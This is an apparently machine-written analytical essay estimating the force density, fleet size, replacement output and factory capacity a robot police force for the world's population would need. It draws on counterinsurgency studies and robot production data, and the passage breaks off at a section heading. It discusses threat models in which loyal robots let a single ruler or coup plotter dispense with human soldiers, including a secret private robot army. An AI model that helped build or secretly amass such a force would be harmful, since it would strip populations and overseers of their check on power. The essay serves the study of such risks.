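# What a robot police force for billions of people would need in factories, power and repair

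## The question and the calculation that answers it

An enforcement fleet is all the drones, ground robots and fixed sensors that a government, or whoever else controls a territory, uses to watch, deter, detain or fight the people who live there. No country has a fleet that could replace its police and army, but parts of one exist. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) describes how police agencies already use robots to find missing people, reach barricaded suspects, collect evidence and, in rare cases, apply force. In December 2024, a Ukrainian National Guard brigade overran Russian positions near Lyptsi with armed ground vehicles and several kinds of drone. Soldiers piloted the machines from elsewhere, and no Ukrainian was on the battlefield, as Severini recounts in *War by Other Means* (2026).

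A robot police force draws no wages and cannot desert, but it needs factories, electricity, spare parts, repair and a steady supply of new machines to replace those that wear out or that people destroy. The questions are how much of this it would need to police billions of people, what share of industrial output that would take, and whether opponents could cut off the supply. Writing on automated repression tends to leave these quantities out.

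### Why rulers have needed people

Police and soldiers have some power over any government that depends on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence step by step, argues that a government cannot do too much harm to its security forces, or to the part of the population they come from, because those forces could overthrow it or let somebody else do so. Individual officers and whole units can also refuse orders. Ordinary citizens have leverage too, because the state depends on their taxes and labour. States that depend on oil revenue instead tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

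*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, bases its warning on the observation that even dictators need other people to fight, administer and work for them, which spreads power through a society whether the dictator likes it or not. Anyone planning a coup today has to win over soldiers. Robots that could fully replace soldiers, and that obeyed one person, would remove that step, and a workforce of machines could then make strikes and civil disobedience useless against the new ruler. The argument assumes AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, and it assumes that somebody makes the machines loyal to a person despite pressure to make them follow the law. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also argues that existing autocracies depend on humans to carry out orders, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be. In *The Adolescence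 of Technology*, he imagines millions or billions of armed drones suppressing dissent by following every citizen around.

Roff described the idea in 2016, before the current AI boom, on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. The post draws on a theory that leaders survive by keeping a coalition of supporters supplied with money, goods and status. A leader who can automate the monitoring and the violence has fewer people to pay. Roff considered two objections. The first is that a ruler still needs institutions, and people staff institutions. Roff granted this but replied that every earlier system of terror relied on corruptible and fickle humans, so history is a poor guide to one that doesn't. The second is that populations eventually rise up against terror. Roff answered only that they may or may not, depending on the regime's money and technology, which seems about right. A reader's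 comment under the post describes a more modest version that needs no advanced AI. Riot-control robots could be operated remotely by a few unarmed people, concentrated in a handful of buildings where a small number of armed loyalists could watch them.

Severini finds that a ruler who no longer depended on citizens would depend instead on the firms that design, make and maintain the machines. Ukraine and Russia have both gone to great lengths to keep access to Starlink, the satellite internet service, and during the Iran war SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over the subscription for controlling unmanned munitions until each drone cost twice as much. The machines therefore free a ruler from people only to the extent that they can be supplied without people. If humans still run the mines, power stations and repair shops, the ruler has traded dependence on police officers for dependence on technicians,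 who can also refuse. Forethought's most extreme scenario, a secret build-up of a private robot army, avoids this problem by assuming that machines do the designing and manufacturing too. The report notes that building a serious military force currently takes many people a long time and is nearly impossible to hide.

### From population to yearly demand

The calculation is a chain, and each link needs one new piece of information.

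- Population × force density ÷ 1,000 = officer-equivalents. Force density is the number of security personnel, or machines standing in for them, per 1,000 inhabitants. An officer-equivalent is the enforcement work that one human officer does in a year.
- Officer-equivalents × machines per officer-equivalent = fleet size, N.
- N then sets three yearly demands: new machines, electricity and repair work.
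- The value of those three, divided by what the economy makes in a year, gives the share of output that the fleet takes up.

The second step, which assumes one robot per officer, is less certain than it looks. A Chinese government-funded study, which Chen reports in *Chinese robocop can boost police patrol resources tenfold, study finds*, found that a typical patrol robot could cover 80 km of streets and make more than 200 suspect checks a day, over ten times the average officer's workload. If that ratio held for all police work, the fleet could be a tenth of the size. But the field data came from a single city, Hangzhou, and covered patrols and identity checks, the parts of police work that suit a machine best. They left out tasks such as searching a house or separating two people in a fight. Until there are data on those tasks, one robot per officer is a simple assumption that can easily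 be changed.

The demand for new machines follows from a short formula. Let L be the service life, the years a machine lasts before wear makes it cheaper to replace than to repair. Let a be the attrition rate, the share of the fleet that people destroy, capture or disable in a year. If the machines' ages are evenly spread, N/L of them wear out each year, and opponents remove another a × N. To hold the fleet at a constant size, factories must make

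**replacement output = N × (1/L + a)**

If machines last three years, a third of the fleet wears out every year, so attacks matter little until opponents can remove machines at a similar rate. In a war, attacks can remove more machines than wear does. An attrition rate above 1 is possible and means that the force loses more machines in a year than it has at any one time.

The formula gives a slightly high figure if every machine lasts exactly L years, because some of the machines that a crowd burns would have worn out soon anyway. With a three-year lifetime and 10% attrition, the formula gives 43% of the fleet a year, while a more careful count gives about 39%. The overestimate never exceeds roughly 30%, whatever the lifetime and attrition rate, which is small compared with the uncertainty about attrition.

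### A city of one million

Boston has one sworn officer for every 317 residents, according to Goodall's *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024). Rounded down, that is a force density of 3 per 1,000. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes a service life of three years for a humanoid robot in round-the-clock use, though hardly any such robots have worked that long. The 10% attrition rate and the one-for-one replacement of officers with robots are chosen only to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

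| Step | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Officer-equivalents | 1,000,000 × 3 ÷ 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Ground robots (N) | 3,000 × 1 | 3,000 |
| Lost to wear | 3,000 ÷ 3 | 1,000 a year |
| Lost to attack | 3,000 × 0.1 | 300 a year |
| Replacement output | 1,000 + 300 | 1,300 a year |
| Electricity, for each 100 watts of average draw per robot | 3,000 × 0.1 kW × 8,760 hours | 2.6 GWh a year |
| Repair, for each 100 hours of work per robot | 3,000 × 100 hours | 300,000 hours a year, or about 170 full-time technicians |

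Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the world made roughly 16,000 humanoids in 2025. This one city, policed at Boston's ordinary density, would need 8% of that number every year as replacements. 80,000 Hours gives a price of about $100,000 for a humanoid in 2025, which makes the yearly bill for replacements $130 million, or $130 per resident. It expects the price to fall to $10,000 after a thousandfold rise in production, which would reduce the bill to $13 per resident.

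### Four distinctions on which estimates fail

The city's first 3,000 robots are a stock, bought once, and the 1,300 replacements it needs each year are a flow. In a little over two years the replacements outnumber the original purchase, so an estimate that prices only the first fleet misses most of the cost over a decade. The opposite mistake is to compare the one-off purchase with a single year's output and treat the result as a permanent burden. Published robot figures include both stocks and flows. Epoch AI's 16,000 is a year's production, whereas a sceptic in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is describing a stock when he expects 10 to 20 years between a working humanoid prototype and "100 million or a billion" robots in use. The timing of purchases also affects the flow. If the city buys all 3,000 robots in one year, most of them wear out together three years later,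 and the factories face a surge followed by a lull. Replacements settle at 1,300 a year only once the robots' ages have spread out.

**Sales and value added.** Suppose a robot sells for $10,000. Its maker bought $6,000 of parts, and the parts makers bought $2,000 of materials from mines that bought nothing from anyone. Adding up everybody's sales gives $18,000, because this counts the materials three times and the parts twice. Value added is an industry's sales minus what it buys from other industries. It is $4,000 for the robot maker, $4,000 for the parts makers and $2,000 for the mines, which adds up to $10,000, the price of the robot. Gross domestic product (GDP) is essentially the value added of all industries together, so the calculation should use value added in both the numerator and the denominator. The robot's price also already includes the electricity its factory uses, so only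 the electricity for running the fleet is added separately.

A related mistake is to compare the full $10,000 with manufacturing's value added alone, because miners, hauliers and power companies earned part of that $10,000.

**Average and peak.** A police force large enough for an ordinary day may be far too small for a day when the government's survival is at stake. In Goodall's figures for Boston, with officers on alternating 12-hour shifts, one is on duty for every 634 residents, while the standard ratio for crowd control is one officer per 100 attendees. He concludes that a lockdown would take a sixfold increase in police presence, which no city that spends a fifth of its payroll on police could sustain for long. Sixfold is an extreme figure because it treats every resident as a member of the crowd, but a smaller crowd could still occupy every available robot. Robots do not work shifts,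 but they do need charging and break down. If half of the example city's 3,000 robots are fit for duty at a given moment, a crowd of 150,000 would occupy all of them at the same ratio.

Goodall finds the same thing with remote drivers for automated cars. If each car needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours, about 19,000 operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. If every car needed help at once, 147,000 vehicles would be waiting in Boston alone. A robot police fleet built for average demand can borrow machines from quiet places, as long as those places stay quiet and the machines arrive in time. Building for the peak makes the fleet several times larger, and its batteries age even though it sits idle for most of the year.

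**Today's economy and a future one.** Epoch AI assumes throughout that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the scale-up, while Forethought considers a world in which AI has replaced most of them. Either assumption is fine, but an estimate that mixes numbers from the two will be wrong. The easiest mistake to make is with the $10,000 robot. 80,000 Hours reaches that price by assuming that costs fall 20% with each doubling of output, over ten doublings from perhaps 10,000 robots a year. The price therefore applies once the world makes some ten million humanoids annually, and an estimate that combines it with the factories of 2025 assumes that the scale-up has already happened. Dividing the cost of a fleet at 2025 prices by the output of an economy that robots have multiplied makes the opposite error and overstates the burden.

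### What others have estimated

There seems to be no published version of the full calculation, from population to share of economic output. The nearest is a figure for surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software interprets the feed, and human officers review whatever looks suspicious and can send a response unit or a drone. He calculates that at around $140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world population would take less than 1% of world GDP. He offers the price as an example of what might become affordable and does not work out how many drones or response units the system would need. The city's replacement robots come to nearly the same amount per head, $130 at 2025 prices. Enforcement may therefore cost about as much again as surveillance, although the $130 covers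 neither electricity nor repair.

Other writers give numbers of machines without working out how they would be supplied. Amodei has warned that a single leader could in theory control an army of 10 million drones (Business Today, *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million-drone army*, 2026). Spread over the world, that is 1.2 drones per 1,000 people. The drones that follow every citizen in his essay would number at least 1,000 per 1,000 people. The second figure is more than 800 times the first, so the force density should be fixed before factories are discussed. One commenter in the forum thread *It would allow a small number of people to concentrate* did start with supply, asking how many employees it would take to make a robot army large enough to take over a population, but doubted that anyone in the discussion could estimate it accurately.

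That doubt is fair for a single number but weaker for a range. The range here comes from three test fleets of 25, 166 and 332 million ground robots, each robot paired with one small drone, for a world of 8.3 billion people. That is about 3, 20 and 40 ground robots per 1,000 people, so the smallest fleet is the example city's fleet repeated 8,300 times. They are illustrations, not forecasts. No government has announced a plan for any of them, and the arithmetic has no bearing on how likely one is.

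## How many enforcers, and how many machines

The smallest test fleet has 3 robots per 1,000 people, roughly the ratio of police to people in a typical country. The other two fleets, at 20 and 40 per 1,000, use densities from American research on how many soldiers it takes to hold off an insurgency, and the evidence for those figures is weaker than their frequent use suggests. There is even less data on how many robots it would take to replace one officer.

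### Police in ordinary times

In 2006 the median country had about 300 police officers per 100,000 inhabitants, according to a United Nations analysis. The highest regional medians, around 400, were in West Asia and in Eastern and Southern Europe, and only nine countries reported fewer than 100. These numbers are old, but the median had barely changed since 2002, and newer European data look similar. Eurostat counted an average of 341 officers per 100,000 people in the EU over 2020 to 2022, according to Wahl's *Eurostat Statistics on Prisons in 2022*. A recent worldwide figure is harder to find. Countries report their own numbers to the UN, and the compilation behind Our World in Data's *Police officers per 1,000 people* (2023) stops in 2015, and the number of countries it covers varies from year to year.

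Multiplying the median by the world's population probably gives too many officers, because a median counts a small country and India equally, whereas the world total depends mostly on the largest countries. GroundUp's *How the size of South Africa’s police force compares to other countries* puts India, Nigeria and Kenya below South Africa in police per person. If the most populous countries have fewer police per person than the median, 25 million is more than the number of officers now working, and the smallest test fleet would mean heavier policing for much of humanity.

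The number of police also depends on who counts as an officer. The United States had about 2.3 sworn officers per 1,000 people in the mid-1990s, or 3.1 if civilian police staff are included, according to Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). Big cities have more. The military historian John McGrath looked at several major American cities and suggested that an occupying army should set aside 4.1 soldiers per 1,000 residents for police duties alone. None of these figures includes the army or paramilitary units that a government keeps in reserve to support its police.

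An estimator can therefore use 3 per 1,000 for a population that mostly goes along with being governed. The population's consent matters more than who governs it. After October 1945 the United States policed most of its zone of occupied Germany with one constable for every 450 civilians, or 2.2 per 1,000, which Quinlivan judges entirely adequate for keeping public order and controlling the black market. Goode (2010) argues in *A Historical Basis for Force Requirements in Counterinsurgency* that so few were enough because the Germans had been soundly defeated and put up essentially no resistance. The number of police is also a poor guide to how orderly a place is. South Africa has more police per person than Canada or Japan, where violent crime is far rarer.

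### Where 20 per 1,000 comes from

Quinlivan, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, wanted to know how many troops it takes to restore order in a failing state. Soldiers had often based the number on how many guerrillas they faced. He argued that the size of the population matters more, because most of the force is busy protecting civilians from insurgents and controlling civilians' movements so that they cannot feed or hide the fighters. Both jobs grow with the number of inhabitants. He then added up the police and soldiers that governments had used in past operations.

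| Operation | Security forces | Population | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission in Cambodia | 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
| Indian campaign in Punjab | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
| British campaign in Malaya, 1952 | 111,000 | 5.5 million | 20 |
| British forces in Northern Ireland | 32,000 | 1.6 million | 20 |

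The last two rows did much to make 20 per 1,000 well known. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) recounts that Quinlivan applied the ratio to Iraq in 2003 and calculated a need for 500,000 foreign troops for 25 million Iraqis. In 2006 the US Army and Marine Corps adopted 20 per 1,000 as the minimum in their counterinsurgency manual and gave 20 to 25 as the usual range. Goode thinks this range rests at least partly on Quinlivan's observation that British forces peaked at about 20 per 1,000 in Malaya and Northern Ireland, and that international forces in Bosnia and Kosovo reached 20 to 25.

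This is weak evidence for a rule. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and warned that the forces in them did not always win. A handful of campaigns also cannot show that a smaller force would have failed. Goode points out that governments often keep adding troops for a while after they have largely beaten the insurgents, so peak numbers are a poor guide to what a campaign needed. The foreword to McGrath's *Boots on the Ground* (2006) attributes the figure to "some questionable assumptions".

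Force density depends on who is counted. In Malaya the British also had a Home Guard of 210,000, though not all of them were armed or active at any one time. Including them raises the density from 20 to 58 per 1,000. In Cambodia the UN mission supervised about 60,000 local police, and including them raises the density to almost 9 per 1,000. The density of a robot fleet can likewise change several times over depending on whether it includes fixed cameras, unarmed delivery robots that can report what they see, or drones in storage. The test fleets therefore count only ground robots that could stand in for an officer.

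The cases do show that governments can reach and sustain 20 per 1,000 people, as Britain did in Northern Ireland for more than 25 years. Quinlivan doubted that an outside force could do so in a large country. Holding one city of a million people at more than 10 per 1,000 could tie up about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions, and he thought some states had populations too large for any foreign force to stabilise. For a robot force, the limit would be the supply of machines rather than soldiers.

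### Does a denser force win more often?

The most usable numbers come from Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010), in *Force Sizing for Stability Operations*, a study that the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) did for the Pentagon. They took 41 counterinsurgency campaigns since the Second World War and fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of an outcome changes with some quantity. A force of 16 per 1,000 came out with a 50% chance of success and a force of 40 with a 75% chance. If the curve has the usual logistic form, these two points fix the rest of it. Writing d for force density:

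**probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.046 × (d − 16)))**

This formula gives a 55% chance of success at 20 per 1,000 and 90% at 64. Each extra 24 per 1,000 triples the odds of success, so going from 75% to 90% takes the same increase in force as going from 50% to 75%. The formula gives 36% at 3 per 1,000 and still gives 32% with no force at all, which is a good reason not to rely on its estimates for very small forces.

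Kneece and colleagues also counted as a success every campaign in which the insurgents failed to defeat the government's forces militarily, including stalemates and cases where the insurgents later got what they wanted through politics. Goode mentions the French in Algeria, who prevailed militarily and then conceded independence. When Kneece and colleagues counted only outright wins, the link with force density was no longer statistically significant. If density made no difference, a link as strong as the one they found would turn up by chance about 25% of the time for outright wins, against 1% for avoiding defeat. Even the link with avoiding defeat is significant only if they calculate density from the population of the area where the fighting took place, instead of the whole country, and score as indecisive several campaigns that other researchers scored as defeats.

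For a ruler who mainly wants to stay in power, "not defeated militarily" may be close to the right definition. But Kneece and colleagues worried about the size and quality of the data used for the curve, so they made a second set of projections by another method. They found that their estimates for a given country could differ by a factor of two or more.

Friedman's larger 2011 study found no support for a threshold of 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants or for any other benchmark. He took 171 insurgencies from an existing dataset covering the period since the First World War and used 400 additional sources to fill in troop and population numbers. According to the Dupuy Institute's summary in *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016), he found that more troops per inhabitant in the contested area went with more government success, but the effect was small. Raising the density from 5 to 80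 per 1,000 increased the probability of success by less than 15%, whereas the IDA formula has it rising from 38% to 95% over the same range.

Other researchers found no effect of density. Hossack, at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, examined 34 campaigns, and the Dupuy Institute, which studies past wars statistically, examined 83. Two analyses from the US Army's Center for Army Analysis reached different conclusions. Blaho and Kaiser dropped density from their model because it did not predict outcomes, while Goode used 42 cases from the same database to estimate the force needed to halt and reverse a rise in violence. His minimum was 2.8 soldiers per 1,000 residents, with more needed as violence increases. That is about the density of ordinary police, so by his estimate the smallest test fleet could only just contain a weak insurgency.

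The studies disagree partly because their datasets differ on who won. The IDA team compared how five datasets scored the same 36 conflicts and found that all five agreed on only 11, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III*, so no regression on those outcomes can be precise. The studies broadly agree that larger forces have tended to do better, but they disagree on how much better.

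### Counting opponents instead of inhabitants

Several of the studies that found no link between density and winning did find one between winning and the ratio of government forces to insurgents. In the Dupuy Institute's data, governments whose forces outnumbered the insurgents by more than 10 to 1 nearly always won. But against insurgencies with broad popular support, governments lost every time at 5 to 1 or less, about half the time between 6 to 1 and 10 to 1, and a quarter of the time above that. Hossack's estimates are lower, with a 47% chance of winning at 10 to 1 and only 77% at 100 to 1.

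Goode and the IDA team rejected this measure because nobody knows how many insurgents there were. Chris Lawrence, who led the Dupuy Institute's work, replied that the counts are probably off by around half, not by a factor of ten, and that random errors of that size don't change the results much. He may be right about past wars. For a future war, though, using this measure would require predicting how many people will take up arms, which is harder than estimating the population.

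The ratio is still a useful check on the test fleets. If each robot replaces one soldier and the government wants ten robots for every insurgent, 3 robots per 1,000 inhabitants can handle an insurgency of 0.03% of the population, or about 2.5 million people worldwide. At 20 per 1,000 the limit is 0.2%, or about 17 million people, and at 40 it is 0.4%, or about 33 million. If 1% of people took up arms, the same rule would call for 100 robots per 1,000 inhabitants, or 830 million machines, so the force might need to be bigger than the largest test fleet.

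All of this evidence concerns human forces, and some of the patterns may not hold for machines. Goode found that a force with a larger share of local personnel can be smaller, and the IDA analysis found that forces made up largely of troops from developed countries were less successful. Local soldiers speak the language, know who belongs in a village and have relatives who pass them information. A robot could speak every language, but it would have no relatives to inform it, and people may be less willing to give information to a machine they see as an occupier.

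The size of the force also depends on its purpose. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that protecting and coercing a population takes more troops than hunting insurgents. It also finds that, for armies operating abroad, coercion takes more troops than winning people over. A fleet built for repression would probably need to be at the larger end of the range. India's campaign in Punjab, which critics accused of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, still took 115,000 people.

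### The three test fleets

The table sets each test fleet beside the evidence for its density.

| Force density | Officer-equivalents | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per 1,000 | 25 million | Ordinary policing of people who mostly comply |
| 20 per 1,000 | 166 million | The US manual's minimum against an insurgency, about 55% on the IDA curve |
| 40 per 1,000 | 332 million | A 75% chance of avoiding military defeat on the IDA curve, much less certain on Friedman's results |

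The densities in the last two rows already include police, so nobody should add the first row to them.

Applying 20 or 40 per 1,000 to everyone on Earth assumes that every place rebels at once. Historical insurgencies usually affected part of a country, which is why the IDA team divided by the population of the contested area. A more realistic fleet would have a high density where there is revolt and a low one elsewhere. If a fraction f of the world is in revolt and gets 40 per 1,000 while everyone else gets 3:

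**officer-equivalents = 332 million × f + 25 million × (1 − f)**

The total comes to 56 million if a tenth of the world is in revolt and 102 million if a quarter is. The middle test fleet could police a revolt by 46% of humanity at 40 per 1,000 and still police the rest normally, which is a much more extreme situation than "20 per 1,000" suggests.

The saving disappears if robots cannot move between regions. If ten regions, each under its own government, all have to be ready for a revolt, each needs its own 40 robots per 1,000 people, and the total returns to 332 million even if only one region ever rebels. A single world government could therefore use a much smaller fleet than ten rival governments would need in total.

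### How many robots replace one officer

An officer who works 40 hours a week for 45 weeks works 1,800 hours a year. A robot's availability is the share of time it is fit for duty and not charging, under repair or waiting for parts. At an assumed availability of 60%, which depends heavily on batteries and repair, a robot works about 5,250 hours a year (0.6 × 8,760), almost three times as many as the officer. If it gets a third as much done per hour, one robot does about the work of one officer.

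The general formula uses A for availability and r for the work a robot does in an hour relative to an officer:

**robots per officer-equivalent = 1,800 ÷ (8,760 × A × r)**

For the middle test fleet, with 166 million officer-equivalents, the number of robots changes as follows.

| Availability | r = 1/10 | r = 1/3 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 850 million | 256 million | 85 million |
| 60% | 570 million | 170 million | 57 million |
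| 80% | 430 million | 128 million | 43 million |

The middle cell is 170 million rather than 166 million because the exact ratio is 1.03. The fleet size varies twentyfold between opposite corners of the table, more than the thirteenfold difference between the smallest and largest test fleets. Most of this variation comes from r. Engineers can measure availability in any pilot project, but setting r requires deciding what police work is.

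The Hangzhou study gives one data point, a robot that did ten times an officer's daily workload. If the robot was on duty for 14.4 hours a day (60% availability) and the officer for eight, the robot did five or six times as much per hour. That is roughly 17 times the one-third of an officer's hourly output assumed for the middle fleet, and it would shrink that fleet to about 10 million.

However, the slower tasks that the study left out affect the size of the fleet far more. Suppose half of an officer's hours go on patrols and checks, which the robot does 5.6 times as fast, and the other half on searches, arrests and disputes, which it does at speed s relative to an officer. The robot then needs 0.5 ÷ 5.6 + 0.5 ÷ s hours to cover one officer-hour. The one-for-one assumption requires this total to be three hours, so s must be about 0.17. The assumption therefore implies that robots handle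 the difficult half of the job at about a sixth of human speed. Even if they patrolled infinitely fast, the total would fall only from 3 hours to 2.9, whereas making them twice as fast at the difficult half would almost halve the total and the fleet.

If s is zero, no number of robots is enough and the government has to keep human officers for those tasks. Under the same half-and-half split, the smallest test fleet would leave more than 12 million people in uniform, and the ruler would still depend on their obedience.

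Data from robots in service today do not establish the value of s. Hangzhou's robot traffic squad has no power of arrest, and its reported results count violations deterred, which are cases where people complied when a machine told them to. Enforcement is harder when someone refuses, and a robot without arrest powers then has to call a human. A useful study would compare the hours human officers still spend on a district's incidents after the robots arrive with the hours spent in a similar district without them.

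### Soldiers' hours and the reserve of people off duty

The 1,800 hours are a police officer's working year, but the densities of 20 and 40 per 1,000 also include soldiers, who work longer hours in the field. A soldier on duty 12 hours a day all year works 4,380 hours. If a robot does a third as much per hour as a soldier, it would take 2.5 robots to match that, and the middle fleet would need 415 million robots instead of 166 million.

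Two things reduce the number of robots needed to replace a human force. First, some of the troops in the historical counts cooked, drove lorries or did paperwork, and this estimate counts a robot fleet's support work separately, as repair. If half the force was support, the 2.5 falls to 1.25. Second, armies need people at home to relieve those in the field. In Quinlivan's example, an army with a fifth of its units deployed on six-month tours gives each soldier 24 months between tours, so it has five soldiers on the payroll for each one in the field. Robots need repair, which availability already covers, but they don't need two years at home between tours. The saving in personnel for an occupation far from home is therefore much larger than one officer per robot. Domestic police already live at home, so replacing them brings no such saving.

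The comparison reverses in a crisis, because the conversion matches the work done over a whole year, but human police can come in on their days off. If 25 million officers each work 1,800 hours a year, an average of about 5 million are on duty at any moment. In an emergency the government can put everyone on alternating 12-hour shifts, as Goodall assumes for Boston, and have 12.5 million on duty at once.

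A fleet of 25 million robots at 60% availability always has 15 million on duty. At a third of an officer's hourly output, they do the work of 5 million officers, and commanders can't raise that number by cancelling days off. Postponing maintenance and charging the machines in advance might add a few million more robots for a day. Without such measures, the fleet would have to grow to about 62 million to match the human peak. An estimate based on yearly hours therefore overstates how well the robots could replace officers when demand is highest.

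### Surveillance instead of patrols

Patrolling officers look for trouble and are close by when it starts. Cameras, microphones and drones can take over the looking, so that the robots only have to respond. Surveillance can do much of the work of controlling who moves where and who supplies whom, which is one of the two jobs that Quinlivan says grow with population. It helps less with the other, protecting people from armed attack, because somebody still has to arrive in time.

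If cameras reliably detect incidents and few happen at once, a city could manage with a much smaller response force on most days, because response times grow more slowly than the fleet shrinks. Suppose a city has 5,000 people per square kilometre and 3 robots per 1,000 people, with 60% of the robots fit for duty. That makes 9 available robots per square kilometre. If they are scattered at random, the nearest one to an incident is on average 1 ÷ (2 × √9) kilometres away in a straight line, or about 170 metres, which takes two minutes at walking pace. With a tenth as many robots, the distance grows only by a factor of the square root of ten, to about 530 metres, which takes a little over six minutes.

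The same reduction adds more time in the countryside. With 50 people per square kilometre, the nearest robot is 1.7 kilometres away at the full density, a 20-minute walk. At a tenth of the density, the walk takes over an hour. Vehicles would help, and the small drone that accompanies each robot in the test fleets could get there first to watch, though it could not detain anyone. Some city districts would also be difficult. Quinlivan describes the dense squatter settlements that troops met in Somalia, which had no planned road access, as extremely hard to patrol or control. A ground robot would face the same alleys, so straight-line distance would be a poor guide to its travel time.

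Surveillance saves money only if it reduces the number of robots enough to cover its own cost. Bostrom puts the cost of monitoring everyone at $140 per person per year. The example city spends only $130 per resident on replacement robots, so at ordinary police densities monitoring would cost more than it could save on replacements. At 20 robots per 1,000 people, with the same prices and losses, replacements cost about $870 per person, and monitoring covers its cost if it shrinks the fleet by 16%. At 40 per 1,000, a reduction of 8% is enough.

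The case for monitoring is weaker if robots are cheap. If the price of a robot falls from $100,000 to $10,000, replacements for a fleet of 20 per 1,000 people cost $87 per person, less than the monitoring. For a fleet of 40 per 1,000 they cost $173, and monitoring would have to eliminate four fifths of the fleet to break even. But cameras and software may get cheaper too, and this comparison leaves out the electricity and repairs that each avoided robot would have needed. A government might still want to monitor everyone to find organisers before they gather a crowd. If it fails to find them, its small response fleet has to face the crowd with a tenth of the machines.

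## Building the machines

If robots last five years, a fifth of the fleet wears out every year. Even without any attacks, the three test fleets would need about 5, 33 and 66 million new ground robots a year to stay the same size. If robots lasted only three years, as in the example city, the figures would be about 8, 55 and 111 million. For comparison, the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

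In April 2026, Epoch AI published what seems to be the most detailed public study of how fast that number could rise. Its researchers looked at how fast production has grown, both recently and in past emergencies, and then worked out how much growth factories and parts would allow.

### What the world makes now

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
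| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The middle test fleet would need as many new robots each year as the world now makes wheeled robots, though most of those are vacuum cleaners. If the number of humanoids kept doubling every six months, there would be about 75 million by 2031, three times the smallest fleet. Epoch AI considers that trend unreliable because it starts from very few robots and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, not work. It trusts the quadruped trend more because customers already buy those robots for inspection, security and surveillance.

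So far the humanoid trend has nearly held. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 and expects more than 50,000 for the year. Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 and expects almost 60,000, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Either forecast implies a doubling every six to seven months from Epoch AI's 16,000. Tao and Zhang (2026) report in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* that a Chinese industry committee counted over 40,000 for the same half-year. That is about twice the other counts, probably because the three groups define humanoids differently.

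Market forecasts for later years are far below what an enforcement fleet would need. The research firm Omdia thinks shipments could pass 1 million a year by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026). That is a fifth of what the smallest test fleet would need for replacements alone.

### Growth after a surge in demand

A government that wanted to replace its police with robots would act more like a government at war than an ordinary customer. Epoch AI therefore looked at how much faster factories expanded when an emergency created sudden demand. A multiplier of 2 means output doubled every year.

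| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
| Small attack drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the emergencies that Epoch AI considers most comparable, the annual growth multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Output of quadruped robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a similar emergency would raise growth to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold a year, doubling output every five to seven months.

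The study then assumes that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and that demand for them rises sharply. By then factories would be making roughly 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year. Emergency growth would raise output to 10–30 million humanoids and 15–60 million quadrupeds a year by the end of 2030.

These figures may be too high for humanoids. American tank output grew quickly partly because car factories switched to making tanks. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing, as humanoids do now, and took four years to become an industry even with massive government funding. But a robot that could do most manual work would be worth far more to its buyers than any product in the table, so companies might invest more than they did in those cases.

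### Factories and the people in them

The first delay is construction. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Epoch AI thinks a robot factory in China could realistically be built in 6 to 9 months with unlimited money, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, building a factory takes two years or more. Refitting an existing car plant is faster there. Ford, for example, converted its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

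Epoch AI estimates factory size from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the American company Agility makes a few hundred humanoids a year. Agility aims to make 10,000 a year there, and Epoch AI assumes it will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot per year. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would require 110 million square feet of factory floor. Making replacements for the largest test fleet would require about 730 million square feet, or 68 square kilometres.

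Epoch AI mostly leaves out the possibility of robots building robots. Based on staffing in battery and car plants, it estimates that 40,000 to 120,000 human workers could run factories making 10 million humanoids a year. At that staffing level, the largest test fleet would need 270,000 to 800,000 assembly workers. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with its planned ratio of workers to robots, the same fleet would need about 5 million.

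Even 5 million assembly workers would be far fewer than the 332 million police and soldiers that a human force of the same density would need, though the 5 million excludes everyone who makes the parts. A ruler who fears disobedience would still have to worry about factory workers, because a strike at a few large plants could stop replacements for the whole fleet.

### The part that runs out first

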